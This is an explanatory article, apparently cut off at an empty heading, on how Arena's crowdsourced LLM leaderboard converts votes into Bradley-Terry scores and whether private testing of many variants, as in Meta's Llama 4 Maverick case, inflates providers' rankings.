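# Rich-get-richer dynamics in crowdsourced leaderboards for language models

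## How votes become a ranking, and how an advantage could feed itself

A crowdsourced leaderboard ranks large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by users' votes. Visitors to a website ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better answer. The site's operators use many thousands of these choices to calculate a score for each model and list the models in order. Older tests mostly use a fixed set of questions with known answers. This works for exam questions but works badly for requests to draft a letter or plan a trip, where nobody can write down the right answer in advance. The fixed questions can also end up in the models' training data. Public votes on fresh questions largely avoid both problems.

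The largest of these leaderboards is Arena, which opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Critics say it favours large developers, who test more versions of their models there, appear in more of the comparisons and collect more of the resulting data. In the critics' view, this helps those developers score higher and gain still more exposure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), referred to here as the 2025 audit, makes the fullest case for this charge. Arena disputes much of it. Much of the disagreement is about how much a difference of ten or fifty points means, which depends on how Arena converts votes into scores.

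### The battle

A visitor to Arena writes any prompt they like. The site sends it to two models and shows the answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B", in a comparison called a battle. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), they then pick a winner, declare a tie or mark both answers as bad. The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* says that a vote cast once the names are visible does not count towards the ranking.

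Models sometimes mention who made them, which compromises their anonymity. The site's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), described a keyword filter that removes conversations containing names such as "GPT" or "Anthropic". In September 2025, the site also began to discard votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

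Arena chooses which models answer the visitor's question, and some of those models have not yet been released. A provider (the company, laboratory or university group that supplies a model) can enter an unreleased version under a codename, see how it performs, and then decide whether to release it. Such a version is called a private variant. If the provider releases it and the model meets Arena's policy, its score appears on the public leaderboard under its official name.

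The site began as a research project by members of LMSYS, a research group centred at the University of California, Berkeley. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) announced it in a post titled *Chatbot Arena*, with a first table built from eight days of votes. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. Chiang and colleagues wrote that leading developers already cited the leaderboard widely, and they listed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among their collaborators. The project became an independent company in April 2025. In 2026, Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the company had annualized revenue of $100 million from paid evaluations. A few months later, in October, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) put its valuation at $3.1 billion.

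### From votes to scores

The obvious way to rank the models would be to count how often each one wins. But a model that meets only weak opponents would then look better than it is. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor one number, its strength, and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two strengths. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

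P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is the constant 2.718. Equal strengths give each side a chance of one half. To find the strengths, a computer searches for the set of numbers under which the votes that people actually cast would have been most probable. A tie enters the calculation as half a win and half a loss.

Only differences matter in this formula, so Arena is free to stretch the scale and shift it. It multiplies each strength by about 174 (which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adds a constant, which yields numbers of the kind that chess players know. On this scale, with R(A) and R(B) for the two Arena scores, the formula becomes

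P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points means odds of 10^0.25 to 1, or 1.78 to 1, which is a win rate of 1.78 / 2.78, or 64%. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a leaderboard update from December of that year, listed OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 at 1118. With a gap of 99 points, the expected result is about 64 wins for GPT-4-Turbo in 100 battles between them, with ties split evenly. A lead of 10 points corresponds to winning only 51.4% of the time.

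The same arithmetic lets the method rank models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200. The odds multiply to about 3.2 to 1, so A should win 76% of its battles against C, provided the method's assumptions hold.

One of these assumptions is that each model has a single, fixed strength against every opponent. LMSYS adopted the method partly because of this assumption. Until December 2023, Arena used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates both players' ratings after every game and makes recent games count more than old ones. That suits a chess player who is improving. LMSYS reasoned that a language model with fixed weights does not improve between games, so all its votes should count equally. This reasoning holds less well for commercial services, whose owners can change the model behind the name without notice. It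 is also not obvious that one number can describe a model that writes good code but bad poems. Chiang and colleagues responded to this last concern by arguing that their method still gives valid error margins for the best-fitting strengths when the formula is only roughly right. However, the best fit then depends on which pairs of models met, and therefore on how Arena chose the contestants.

The method also assumes that voters and questions stay much the same over the period of the votes. In an example from Singh and colleagues, Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis. We can then guess how Tom would do against Ronald at chess, but not at tennis. Arena researchers Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a score computed from the whole history at once will not adapt when the mix of battles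 changes, whereas one updated after each vote will.

LMSYS ran into the problem early, when it separated two versions of GPT-4 in late 2023. The March version scored 1201 and the newer June version 1152, but the March version had stopped collecting votes at the end of June. Users may have preferred the March version, but the users or their questions may also have changed since the summer, or the March version may have gained from never meeting the models that arrived later. LMSYS could not tell which from the score alone. It put the March version back into battles, and after about 1,000 new votes that version was still doing well, which counts against the idea that its score was high only because it was earned under easier conditions.

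Finally, the battles must connect all the models. However you divide the models into two groups, each group must have won at least one battle against the other. If the groups never meet, the gap between their ratings can't be estimated, and if one group wins every battle, the best-fitting gap is infinite. This condition becomes harder to meet as old models leave and new ones never face them, even with thousands of votes per model.

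A further condition, on which Singh and colleagues rely heavily, is that the votes behind a published score are a fair sample of how the model performs. A provider that tests ten variants and publishes only the highest score, a practice called best-of-N selection, has selected partly for quality and partly for luck.

### How sure a score is

Every score comes from a limited number of votes, so it carries some error. If two models are evenly matched, each vote can be treated as a coin toss. After n votes, the share of wins then has a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 0.5/√n, or 50/√n percentage points. Near a 50% share, one percentage point is worth about 7 points of Arena score, so the standard error of the score is about 347/√n. This is about 6 points at 3,000 votes, and halving it takes four times as many votes.

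The rule is approximate. It somewhat understates the error because it treats the opponents' strengths as known exactly. Lopsided matches also provide less information than even ones, so at odds of 10 to 1 the error is about 1.7 times as large for the same number of votes. Arena computes its own margins from the full set of battles, using code it made public when the company was still called LMArena.

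Arena reports the error as a 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true score about 95 times in 100 if the assumptions hold. The interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so a model with 3,000 votes has a margin of about 12 points. Two models with 3,000 votes each need to be about 25 points apart before their intervals stop overlapping. At that gap, the higher-scoring model would win about 54% of the battles between them.

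When models' intervals overlap, their order is uncertain, and Arena has handled this in two ways. Under the older rule, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could share first place. Under the current rule, each model has a raw rank, which is its position by score, and a rank spread, which runs from the best position its interval allows to the worst. Two models are tied if their spreads overlap. An invented example shows the difference between the rules. Models A, B and C have 3,000 votes each, and D, a newcomer, has 300.

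| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank under the older rule | Raw rank now | Rank spread now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1488–1512 | 1 | 1 | 1–3 |
| B | 1490 | 1478–1502 | 1 | 2 | 1–4 |
| C | 1470 | 1458–1482 | 2 | 3 | 2–4 |
| D | 1465 | 1426–1504 | 1 | 4 | 1–4 |

D has the lowest score, but under the older rule it shares first place because it has too few votes for anyone to show yet that it is worse than A. When LMArena changed the rule, it acknowledged that the old method gave high ranks to models with large uncertainty, including new ones.

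*AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (Michigan Engineering, 2025) reports that University of Michigan researchers found Bradley-Terry rankings accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. The researchers warned that a newer model could look stronger than it is. In principle, uneven numbers of comparisons should only widen some of the intervals, but many people read the rank and skip the interval.

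### The suspected loop

The critics' charge amounts to a feedback loop, though they seldom spell out all of it. A provider with money and staff enters more private variants, so its models appear in more battles. Each battle can bring the provider a prompt from a real user, and the provider can use this data to tune its next model to the questions Arena's visitors ask and the answers they like. The tuned model ranks higher, which brings publicity and customers. It also appears in more battles, because Arena deliberately shows the best models more often. The provider then enters the next round with more data and money than before.

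Under the Bradley-Terry model, more battles narrow a model's confidence interval without changing its expected score. Under the older rank rule, a narrower interval was even a slight handicap. More battles can therefore lead to a higher rank only if providers use the resulting data and doing so improves their models' scores. Providers can also gain immediately, without training on that data, by testing many private variants and picking the one with the best score.

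A self-reinforcing lead can also level off. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a 10-point lead brings enough extra exposure and data to add 3 points in the next round, and that those 3 points add 0.9 in the round after. The lead then settles at 10 / (1 − 0.3), or about 14 points, which is a real but limited distortion. The lead would grow without limit only if each point gained brought at least one more, and rivals' progress would still work against it. The actual numbers depend on how strong each link in the loop is, and a single weak link is enough to stop the process.

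Singh and colleagues plot each provider's best score against the number of models it has on the board, and the providers with more models and more battles tend to score higher. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would rich companies building better models that Arena then showed more often. Singh and colleagues grant that capability is an important factor. The overall pattern can't distinguish between the two explanations, so each link in the loop has to be examined separately.

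Whether the loop exists is a separate question from what would be wrong with it. Large companies spend more on computing power, data and researchers, so even a perfectly fair leaderboard would tend to put them near the top. Arena emphasized this in its reply to the audit, writing, "Larger labs naturally submit more models because they develop more models." The company added that any provider may test as many variants as it likes, as long as Arena has the capacity. Cohere, which led the audit, maintains that private testing and oversampling give some models an unfair edge.

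An advantage seems merely to reflect investment when any provider could have had it on the same terms and it improves the model for users. If a company pays for better training data and its answers improve, nobody has grounds to complain about the leaderboard. An advantage is unfair if it depends on permission or information that others did not get, even if it leads to a better model. A score that rises without any improvement in the model misleads readers, even if all providers had equal access. Best-of-N selection can mislead in this way because part of what it selects is luck. The hard cases fall in between, such as a rule that allows everyone unlimited testing. The rule applies equally to a university group and Google, but only Google has 20 variants to test.

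### The 2025 audit and the interests around it

Singh and colleagues released the audit in April 2025. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which develops and sells language models, or at its research arm, Cohere Labs. The other five came from Princeton, Stanford, the University of Waterloo, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and, in one case, both the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The audit covered about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. Its complaints concern private testing, unequal shares of battles and data, and the removal of models from battles, called retirement, after which they get no new votes.

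The evidence behind the figure of 2 million is uneven. Nearly all of those battles come from collections that Arena had published, so anyone can check results that rest on them. The counts of private variants and the estimates of how often each provider's models appeared rest on only about 5,800 battles, which the team gathered from the site between January and March 2025. The study of repeated prompts used some 197,000 conversations that Cohere had received through its own connection to Arena, and outsiders cannot easily check those.

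Cohere competes on the leaderboard it audited, and a finding that Arena favours Google, OpenAI and Meta suits a smaller rival. The paper discloses this interest and lists the Cohere models submitted to Arena. The study began with one of them, Aya Expanse, which was submitted in October 2024 and seemed to the researchers to appear in too few battles. They asked Arena about it that November and learned during the discussions that some providers were privately testing several variants. They later entered private variants of their own to measure the benefit, so Cohere is also in their counts. The Allen Institute also has models on Arena, and the audit includes it among the providers with a small share of battles.

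Arena also has competing interests. It needs providers to supply their models, and it earns money by selling evaluations to model laboratories, among other customers. Stricter rules would therefore do the most harm to the companies whose cooperation it needs most. Its replies may still be right, and several are specific enough to test. But the software developer Simon Willison thought its first response, which stressed that Arena publishes only the score of the model a provider releases, missed the point. He argued that a provider that can test dozens of models and publish the best has a strong incentive to do so, and that the public never learns how the others scored.

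Those unpublished scores are the most direct evidence of how much private testing helps. The audit did not have access to them, so it estimated the effect by simulation and a small experiment with Cohere's own models.

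## Meta's Llama 4: 27 private variants and a ranked version that differed from the release

Outsiders rarely learn how a provider's unreleased models score on Arena. They got a partial view when Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta placed one version of a model on the public leaderboard and released a different one, and Arena then ranked both.

### From second place to 32nd

On Saturday, 5 April, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick, as open-weight models that anyone could download. In a launch post that Willison reproduced, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, praised Maverick's performance for its cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a copy of Arena's table from about that time, hosted on Hugging Face, Gemini has 1440 points from 5,121 votes,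 with a margin of 8 points either way. At a gap of 23 points, Maverick should have won about 47 of every 100 battles against Gemini, a strong result for an open-weight model.

Many readers missed the words "experimental chat version". Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* first reported the second-place ranking, then added a correction because the ranked model was not the Maverick that Meta had released. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) credits the news site TechCrunch with first reporting the fine print, in which Meta described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality". A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Al-Dahle denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test questions. He attributed the uneven quality that users were seeing to implementations that still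 needed work.

On 8 April, Arena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes, and promised to add the downloadable version to the board. By 11 April that version ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It was below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

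It is unclear whether Meta broke a rule. The Verge found nothing in Arena's rules that explicitly forbade what Meta did. But a few weeks later, LMArena wrote in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The experimental Maverick was not publicly available, and Willison told The Verge that its score was "completely worthless" to him because he couldn't use that model. So either Arena did not check which version it was ranking, or it considered a version close to the released model good enough. Arena therefore bears some of the responsibility, and it later tightened its rules on matching versions.

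### What the gap measures

The two Mavericks are close to a natural experiment, because they came from the same company and model family and Arena's voters judged them within days of each other. The main difference was tuning, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed that spring on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In an excerpt that Willison posted, he said it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning.

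Press coverage focused on the downloadable version's rank, so the gap is best known as thirty places rather than as a number of points. Places are an awkward unit because many models can sit within a few points of each other, but the rank does have some statistical meaning. The table on Hugging Face used the older ranking rule, which ranked each model by how many others had confidence intervals entirely above its own. That number was 31 for the downloadable Maverick and one for the experimental version. About thirty models were therefore clearly better than the downloadable version but not clearly better than the experimental one.

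Luck in the votes is a poor explanation for a gap like this. With 2,000 votes, a score has a margin of about 15 points either way, so two identical copies of a model could easily land 10 or 15 points apart, but that difference would shrink as more votes came in. The experimental Maverick scored higher because voters preferred its answers, and there is no reason to think that preference would have faded. Another 100,000 votes would have made its score more precise but no more informative about the model Meta released. Luck does account for part of the gain from picking the best of many private variants.

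The tuning probably accounts for at most thirty places of the difference in rank. If Al-Dahle was right about faulty implementations, and Arena's copy of the downloadable version had the same faults, that version was better than its 32nd place suggests.

The released battles show fairly clearly what Meta had tuned. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured the difference by giving the prompts from the released battles to the downloadable Maverick and pairing its answers with those of the experimental version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait.

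Their measure, called strength, runs from −1 to 1. In this comparison, it equals the share of pairs in which the experimental version showed more of the trait, minus the share in which the downloadable version did. Strength was 0.97 for wordiness, so the experimental version gave the wordier answer in at least 97% of pairs. It was 0.96 for bold and italic text and 0.95 for enthusiasm. The experimental version was also less formal (−0.37) and somewhat worse at following the output format the user requested (−0.14). A few mistakes by the AI judge would hardly matter with differences this large.

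Arena's voters tend to reward some of these traits. In 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024, Findeis and colleagues found that votes went more often to answers with more structured formatting (0.17) and to wordier ones (0.16). The figure for factual correctness was lower, at 0.11. In many pairs the two answers may have been equally accurate, so these figures don't show that voters care more about length than truth. A longer answer can also be more useful. But a Beebom reporter who went through the released Maverick battles described users consistently preferring answers that were too long and often wrong (*Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*).

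LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, recalculated the ranking with extra terms for length, formatting, emojis and tone, to separate style from substance. The experimental Maverick dropped and Claude 3.7, which writes more soberly, rose. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone. The coefficient for emojis was close to zero and slightly negative, so emojis probably won Meta few votes. LMArena cautioned that this evidence is observational, and that a cheerful tone may tend to accompany better answers.

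Style may not explain the whole gap. The experimental version may also have given better answers apart from their style, and the downloadable version may have had its own problems. Meta was at fault for advertising a score that belonged to a different model from the one it released. If it had released the experimental version, the complaint would have been about voters' taste.

According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* early in 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This fits what happened on Arena and doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, which was about training on test questions. LeCun also said that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. Llama 4 is a poor example of a high rank bringing a provider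 lasting benefits, since the favourable publicity lasted only a few days and the embarrassment was still in the news nine months later.

### Counting the private variants

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions that Meta had. Singh and colleagues were collecting battles from Arena in the months before the launch, and they found 27 private variants from Meta on the main board and 16 more on the separate board for questions about images, for a total of 43. The table gives their counts for January to March 2025.

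| Provider | Main board | Additional variants on the vision board |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| xAI, Reka, Alibaba, StepFun | 1 each | 0 |
| Academic laboratories | 0 | 0 |
| Provider unknown | 14 | 0 |

The variants had codenames such as "kronus" or "goblin", so the researchers asked the models who had made them. A script opened about 150 battles a day and entered either "Who are you?" or a longer prompt telling the model to reply with only its name and who had trained it. The script then asked an easy question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena filters out battles in which a model names itself, so the collection should not have affected the scores. For the vision board, the team gathered about 500 battles in March.

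Most of the large counts rest on repeated answers. The variant kronus named Meta 73 times, and Google's enigma named Google 220 times. Others rest on very few answers. Meta's count includes seven variants called "unicorn-engine", numbered 1 to 7, which gave only 18 identifying answers in total, with two giving just one each. Without these seven, Meta's total on the main board would be 20, still twice Google's.

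A model's statement about its origins can also be wrong. Arena was testing routers at the time, which send each question to whichever model seems best suited to it. Five of them identified themselves as ChatGPT, and a sixth named Google as its developer. Singh and colleagues assigned these to Arena because they knew of the project, but they might not have recognized a similar system from another company. Llama is a particular problem because other developers build on its weights. Nvidia's variants identified themselves as "Llama Nemotron", so the researchers could attribute them to Nvidia. A less carefully trained derivative might have identified itself only as Meta's Llama, which would have inflated Meta's count.

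Even if all 14 untraced models belonged to Google, it would have 24 on the main board and Meta would still lead. But a single university model among the 14 would overturn the count of zero for academic laboratories. The audit covered the run-up to Llama 4, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have undercounted providers with fewer launches in those months. LMArena listed the claims in the audit that it considered wrong, and the figure of 27 was not among them.

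The identity answers also suggest that Meta was trying out different personalities. When the researchers asked for a name and a maker, kronus replied, "Llama, trained by Meta." A variant called spider called the question refreshing, gave the same information, wrote "That's it", and then added another paragraph about its training. This resembles the chatty style of the experimental Maverick, although the audit doesn't identify spider as the version Meta later put on the public board. By testing variants this different, a provider can learn which manner voters prefer, as well as which model scores highest.

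### Who could test, who knew and who did

Singh and colleagues describe private testing of many variants as an "unstated policy" that benefited a small group of preferred providers. LMArena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any provider could test models as capacity allowed. It said it had helped Cohere itself evaluate nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for laboratories such as xAI and OpenAI.

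The evidence on formal access favours Arena. The audit documents no case of Arena refusing a provider's request to test several variants. Small companies such as Reka and StepFun each had a private variant on the board, and Cohere entered several after spending months questioning Arena's practices. However, the phrase "as long as we have capacity" leaves Arena a good deal of discretion. If Meta has 43 variants in testing and capacity runs short, Arena has to decide whose models wait. A record of requests, refusals and waiting times would show how it made such decisions.

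The critics have the better case on awareness. Cohere had entered models since March 2024, but its researchers did not learn of parallel private testing until that November. LMArena also promised that a future version of its policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants before release, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear. It is therefore reasonable to call the permission to test many variants in parallel "unstated", though the word is unfair to private testing in general.

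Singh and colleagues go further and infer from the absence of academic variants that Arena had told only certain providers about private testing. This inference is weaker, because a university group that finishes one model a year has little to test privately, even if it knows the rules. Singh and colleagues also suspect that the practice began well before 2025. In November 2024, an experimental Gemini took first place on the 14th, a new version of ChatGPT overtook it on the 20th, and another Gemini took the lead on the 21st. Google can't have developed a new model in a week, so it presumably had more than one candidate ready, but it is a guess that it had tested them side by side on Arena.

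Nobody seriously disputes that some providers used private testing much more than others. LMArena counted nine variants for Cohere, more than the six in the audit's table, partly because LMArena has complete records and counted beyond March. The researchers' sampling may have missed some variants from other providers too. But LMArena chose to compare Cohere with xAI and OpenAI, which had few variants in the audit's count. Meta had 43, far more than Cohere's nine, and Cohere had entered some of its variants specifically to find out how much such testing helped.

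## How much choosing the best variant adds to a score

Best-of-N selection raises a provider's score partly because the chosen variant is better and partly through luck. Singh and colleagues estimated that choosing from 20 variants adds about 50 points from both sources combined. LMArena replied that choosing from even 50 variants adds only about 11 points. Both figures can be roughly right, because LMArena counted only the gain from luck.

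### The luck in a highest score

If a provider enters two identical copies of a model under different codenames, each copy's score is the model's true strength plus an error that depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. The error is as likely to be positive as negative, so each score is fair on its own. But the higher score tends to overstate the model's strength, because it exceeds the pair's average by half the gap between the two scores, which are almost never equal.

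At 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is 347/√3,000, or 6.3 points. The gap between two such scores for the same model has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 9.0 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average size of the gap is about 0.8 times that, or 7.2 points. Picking the higher score therefore adds half of that, 3.6 points, on average.

The same reasoning extends to N copies. The highest of N errors is below some value x only if every one of them is, so if F(x) is the chance that a single error is below x, then

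P(highest error is below x) = F(x)^N

If errors follow a bell curve, the highest error among identical copies averages a multiple of the standard error that depends only on the number of copies: 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With a standard error of 6.3 points, the best of 50 copies therefore gains about 14 points on average (2.25 × 6.3). Ten copies would gain nearly 10 points, so the other 40 add fewer than 5.

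In their appendix, Singh and colleagues replace the exact multiple with a textbook approximation, √(2 ln N), which gives 17.7 points for 50 copies, about a quarter too high. The rule for the standard error is more accurate. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of the leaderboard from spring 2026, lists a margin of 9 points for a model with 4,965 votes and 3 points for one with about 103,000. The rule predicts 9.7 and 2.1, so it works well at the vote counts that matter for a new model.

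How many of the 14 points remain after release depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If it pools them with new ones, the bias shrinks as votes accumulate. After 2,000 new votes, the 3,000 old ones are still three fifths of the total, and about 9 points remain. When the total reaches 27,000, the old votes are one ninth of it, and under 2 points remain. If Arena discards the old votes and scores the model only on new ones, the bias disappears at once, because the new voters played no part in the selection.

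LMArena is therefore right that continued voting gradually removes the effect of luck. But its claim that the bias "quickly goes to zero" is optimistic when a provider quotes its Arena score in a launch announcement, as Meta did with Llama 4, because new votes have barely begun to dilute the bias by then.

### The disputed simulation

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score as the number of variants rose to 50. In the May 2025 version of their paper, the main text and appendix report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but a box summarizing the same section reports about 100 points for only ten. More variants can't produce a smaller gain, so one of these figures must be wrong. The box's figure is probably left over from the April version, since LMArena's objections to the original plot also concern a gain of 100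 points, though for 20 variants.

A gain of 100 points from ten variants is hard to believe. If the best variant scores 100 points above the average, then by symmetry the worst should score about 100 below it, a span of 200 points. On Arena's text leaderboard in September 2026, 200 points separated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 1506, from Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, at 1306. A company's final candidates for a release are not that far apart. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a span of about 100 points, which is wide but conceivable if the variants have very different personalities.

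In *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the original simulation drew numbers from a bell curve centred on 1200 and reported the largest, instead of using the Bradley-Terry model. The result, it says, therefore depended entirely on how wide a curve the researchers chose. LMArena's own simulation, which started from real Arena data and used many identical submissions, produced the figure of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

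The objection about the width is correct, and the revision does not fully answer it. Singh and colleagues now describe generating battles and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to them, but they still chose the spread of the variants' true strengths themselves and report no measurement of how much one company's variants differ.

LMArena's figure is close to the 14 points from the simple calculation. Ties may account for some of the difference, since scoring a tie as half a win adds less noise than a coin toss. The technical note assumes at least 3,000 votes per model, but LMArena said in its public reply that it used to list pre-tested models after 2,000. At 2,000 votes, the simple calculation gives about 17 points for the best of 50 copies.

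The larger problem with LMArena's answer is that it relies on a simulation of 50 identical copies, while providers normally test variants with different training to find out which is better. The simulation accurately measures the gain from luck but leaves out everything else the provider gains.

Singh and colleagues overstate the bias from publishing the best of several variants. They prove that the highest of several varying scores will on average exceed a typical variant's score, and they call the whole excess a bias that never vanishes when variants truly differ, even with unlimited votes. Their mathematics is sound, but a published score is supposed to describe the published variant, so only the part of the excess that comes from luck is an error.

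### When the variants really differ

Suppose the true strengths of a provider's variants follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. Measured scores also include sampling error, which has a standard deviation of 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. The variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √(15² + 6.3²), or 16.3 points. Singh and colleagues traced 27 variants to Meta on the main board. The best of 27 should score 2.00 standard deviations, or about 32.5 points, above the family's average.

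The fraction of this gain that is real equals the share of the variance that comes from true strength, which is 15² / (15² + 6.3²), or 85%. So about 27.6 of the 32.5 points are a real advantage with Arena's voters, and 4.9 are luck. With 27 identical copies, luck would have added 12.7 points. Luck adds less here because real differences between the variants mostly determine which one comes first.

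| Variants tested | Identical: luck at 3,000 votes | Identical: luck left after 2,000 more votes | Spread of 15: total gain at 3,000 votes | of which real | of which luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 25.1 | 21.3 | 3.8 |
| 27 | 12.7 | 7.6 | 32.5 | 27.6 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 8.6 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 5.5 |

The spread of 15 points is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. With a spread of 5, the best of 27 variants would gain about 16 points, but only 6 of those points would be real. With a spread of 26, which is roughly what a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies, it would gain about 53 points, and all but 3 of them would be real. Arena has the scores of every private variant and could settle most of the argument about the size of the gain by publishing the typical spread within a provider, without naming any models.

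It would not settle whether the real part is a problem. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job!" If a company has 27 candidates and Arena's visitors prefer one of them, the company can release that one, and its customers get a model that people like better. On this view, a provider that tests more candidates is making better use of the benchmark.

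Singh and colleagues write that a provider usually ends development with several candidates, each a little better at different things, and has to compromise across many tests to choose one. A clear lead on Arena can tip the choice towards the variant that suits Arena best. Another 100,000 Arena voters would confirm the 27.6 points, but they may not hold for a hospital or a law firm, whose questions differ from those of people who visit a website to compare chatbots.

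Suppose half the variance in the variants' true Arena strength comes from general quality and half from features that appeal only to Arena voters. Selecting on Arena scores then raises both equally, so about 14 of the 27.6 points would carry over to other uses. LMArena is right to call the testing a service if nearly all the variance comes from general quality, but its critics are right to call it fitting to the test if very little does. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, with its long answers and emoticons, suggests that the critics' view is plausible, but we can't infer the usual proportion from one notorious case.

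In another simulation, Singh and colleagues compared two providers' model families, of which family B was somewhat stronger on average. Family A ranked higher when its provider tested several variants and published the best, while family B's provider submitted one model without testing variants first.

With the numbers above, if family B is 20 points stronger on average and its provider submits a typical variant, family A's best of 27 will beat that variant by 12.5 points on the leaderboard. Its true lead among Arena's voters will be 7.6 points, so the leaderboard ranks the two released models correctly but exaggerates the gap. A reader would be wrong to conclude that provider A builds better models, because provider B could also have found a stronger variant by testing more of them.

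### Cohere's experiment with Aya Vision

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tried the strategy on Arena with Cohere's Aya Vision models, which answer questions about images. They submitted two identical copies of the smaller model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. They stopped at two to avoid taking more of the voters' time. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four models ranked between them: InternVL2, Hunyuan, Amazon's Nova Lite and a small Qwen model.

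LMArena objected that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals, which overlap. The May version of the paper includes them, and each copy has a margin of roughly 21 points either way. Dividing each margin by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 11 points per score, and about 15 for the difference. Two identical copies measured this imprecisely will differ by 17 points or more about 27% of the time. Nothing unusual happened, and LMArena was right to say so. (LMArena gives the lower score as 1054, which makes the gap even less remarkable.)

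But the objection does not refute the experiment, because best-of-N selection exploits ordinary noise. A provider with these two scores could publish 1069 and withhold 1052. The higher score was 8.5 points above the pair's average, while the calculation for two copies with these margins of error predicts about 6.

Singh and colleagues call the experiment a conservative lower bound on the benefit of multiple submissions, but that claim is too strong. Margins of 21 points correspond to only about 1,000 votes per copy. At 3,000 votes, two identical copies would differ by 7 points on average, and the luckier one would gain 3.6 points. The experiment used fewer copies than a determined provider would, but its scores were also much noisier than Arena normally allows.

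The team also entered two different variants of the larger model, Aya Vision 32B. Both did well in Cohere's internal tests, and each was slightly better on different benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margins of error are about 27 and 20 points, so these intervals overlap as well, but the difference could still be real. The 38-point gap is 2.2 times its standard error of about 17 points, and two equally strong models would end up at least this far apart only about 3% of the time.

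That would be fairly good evidence that the variants differ if these were the only two scores, but Singh and colleagues describe them as "the extreme ends" of those obtained. If they are the highest and lowest of three scores, the chance of a gap this large between equally good variants rises to about 7%, and with four scores it is about 13%. The higher-scoring variant is probably better, but by less than 38 points.

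Taken at face value, the pair implies a spread in true strength of about 24 points, close to the 26 used to estimate that choosing the best of 20 variants adds 50 points. A single pair is very weak evidence for a spread, especially when it was picked for being far apart. Still, this pair is the only public measurement from Arena of how much deliberately choosing between different candidates can add to a score.

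### What the points are worth in places

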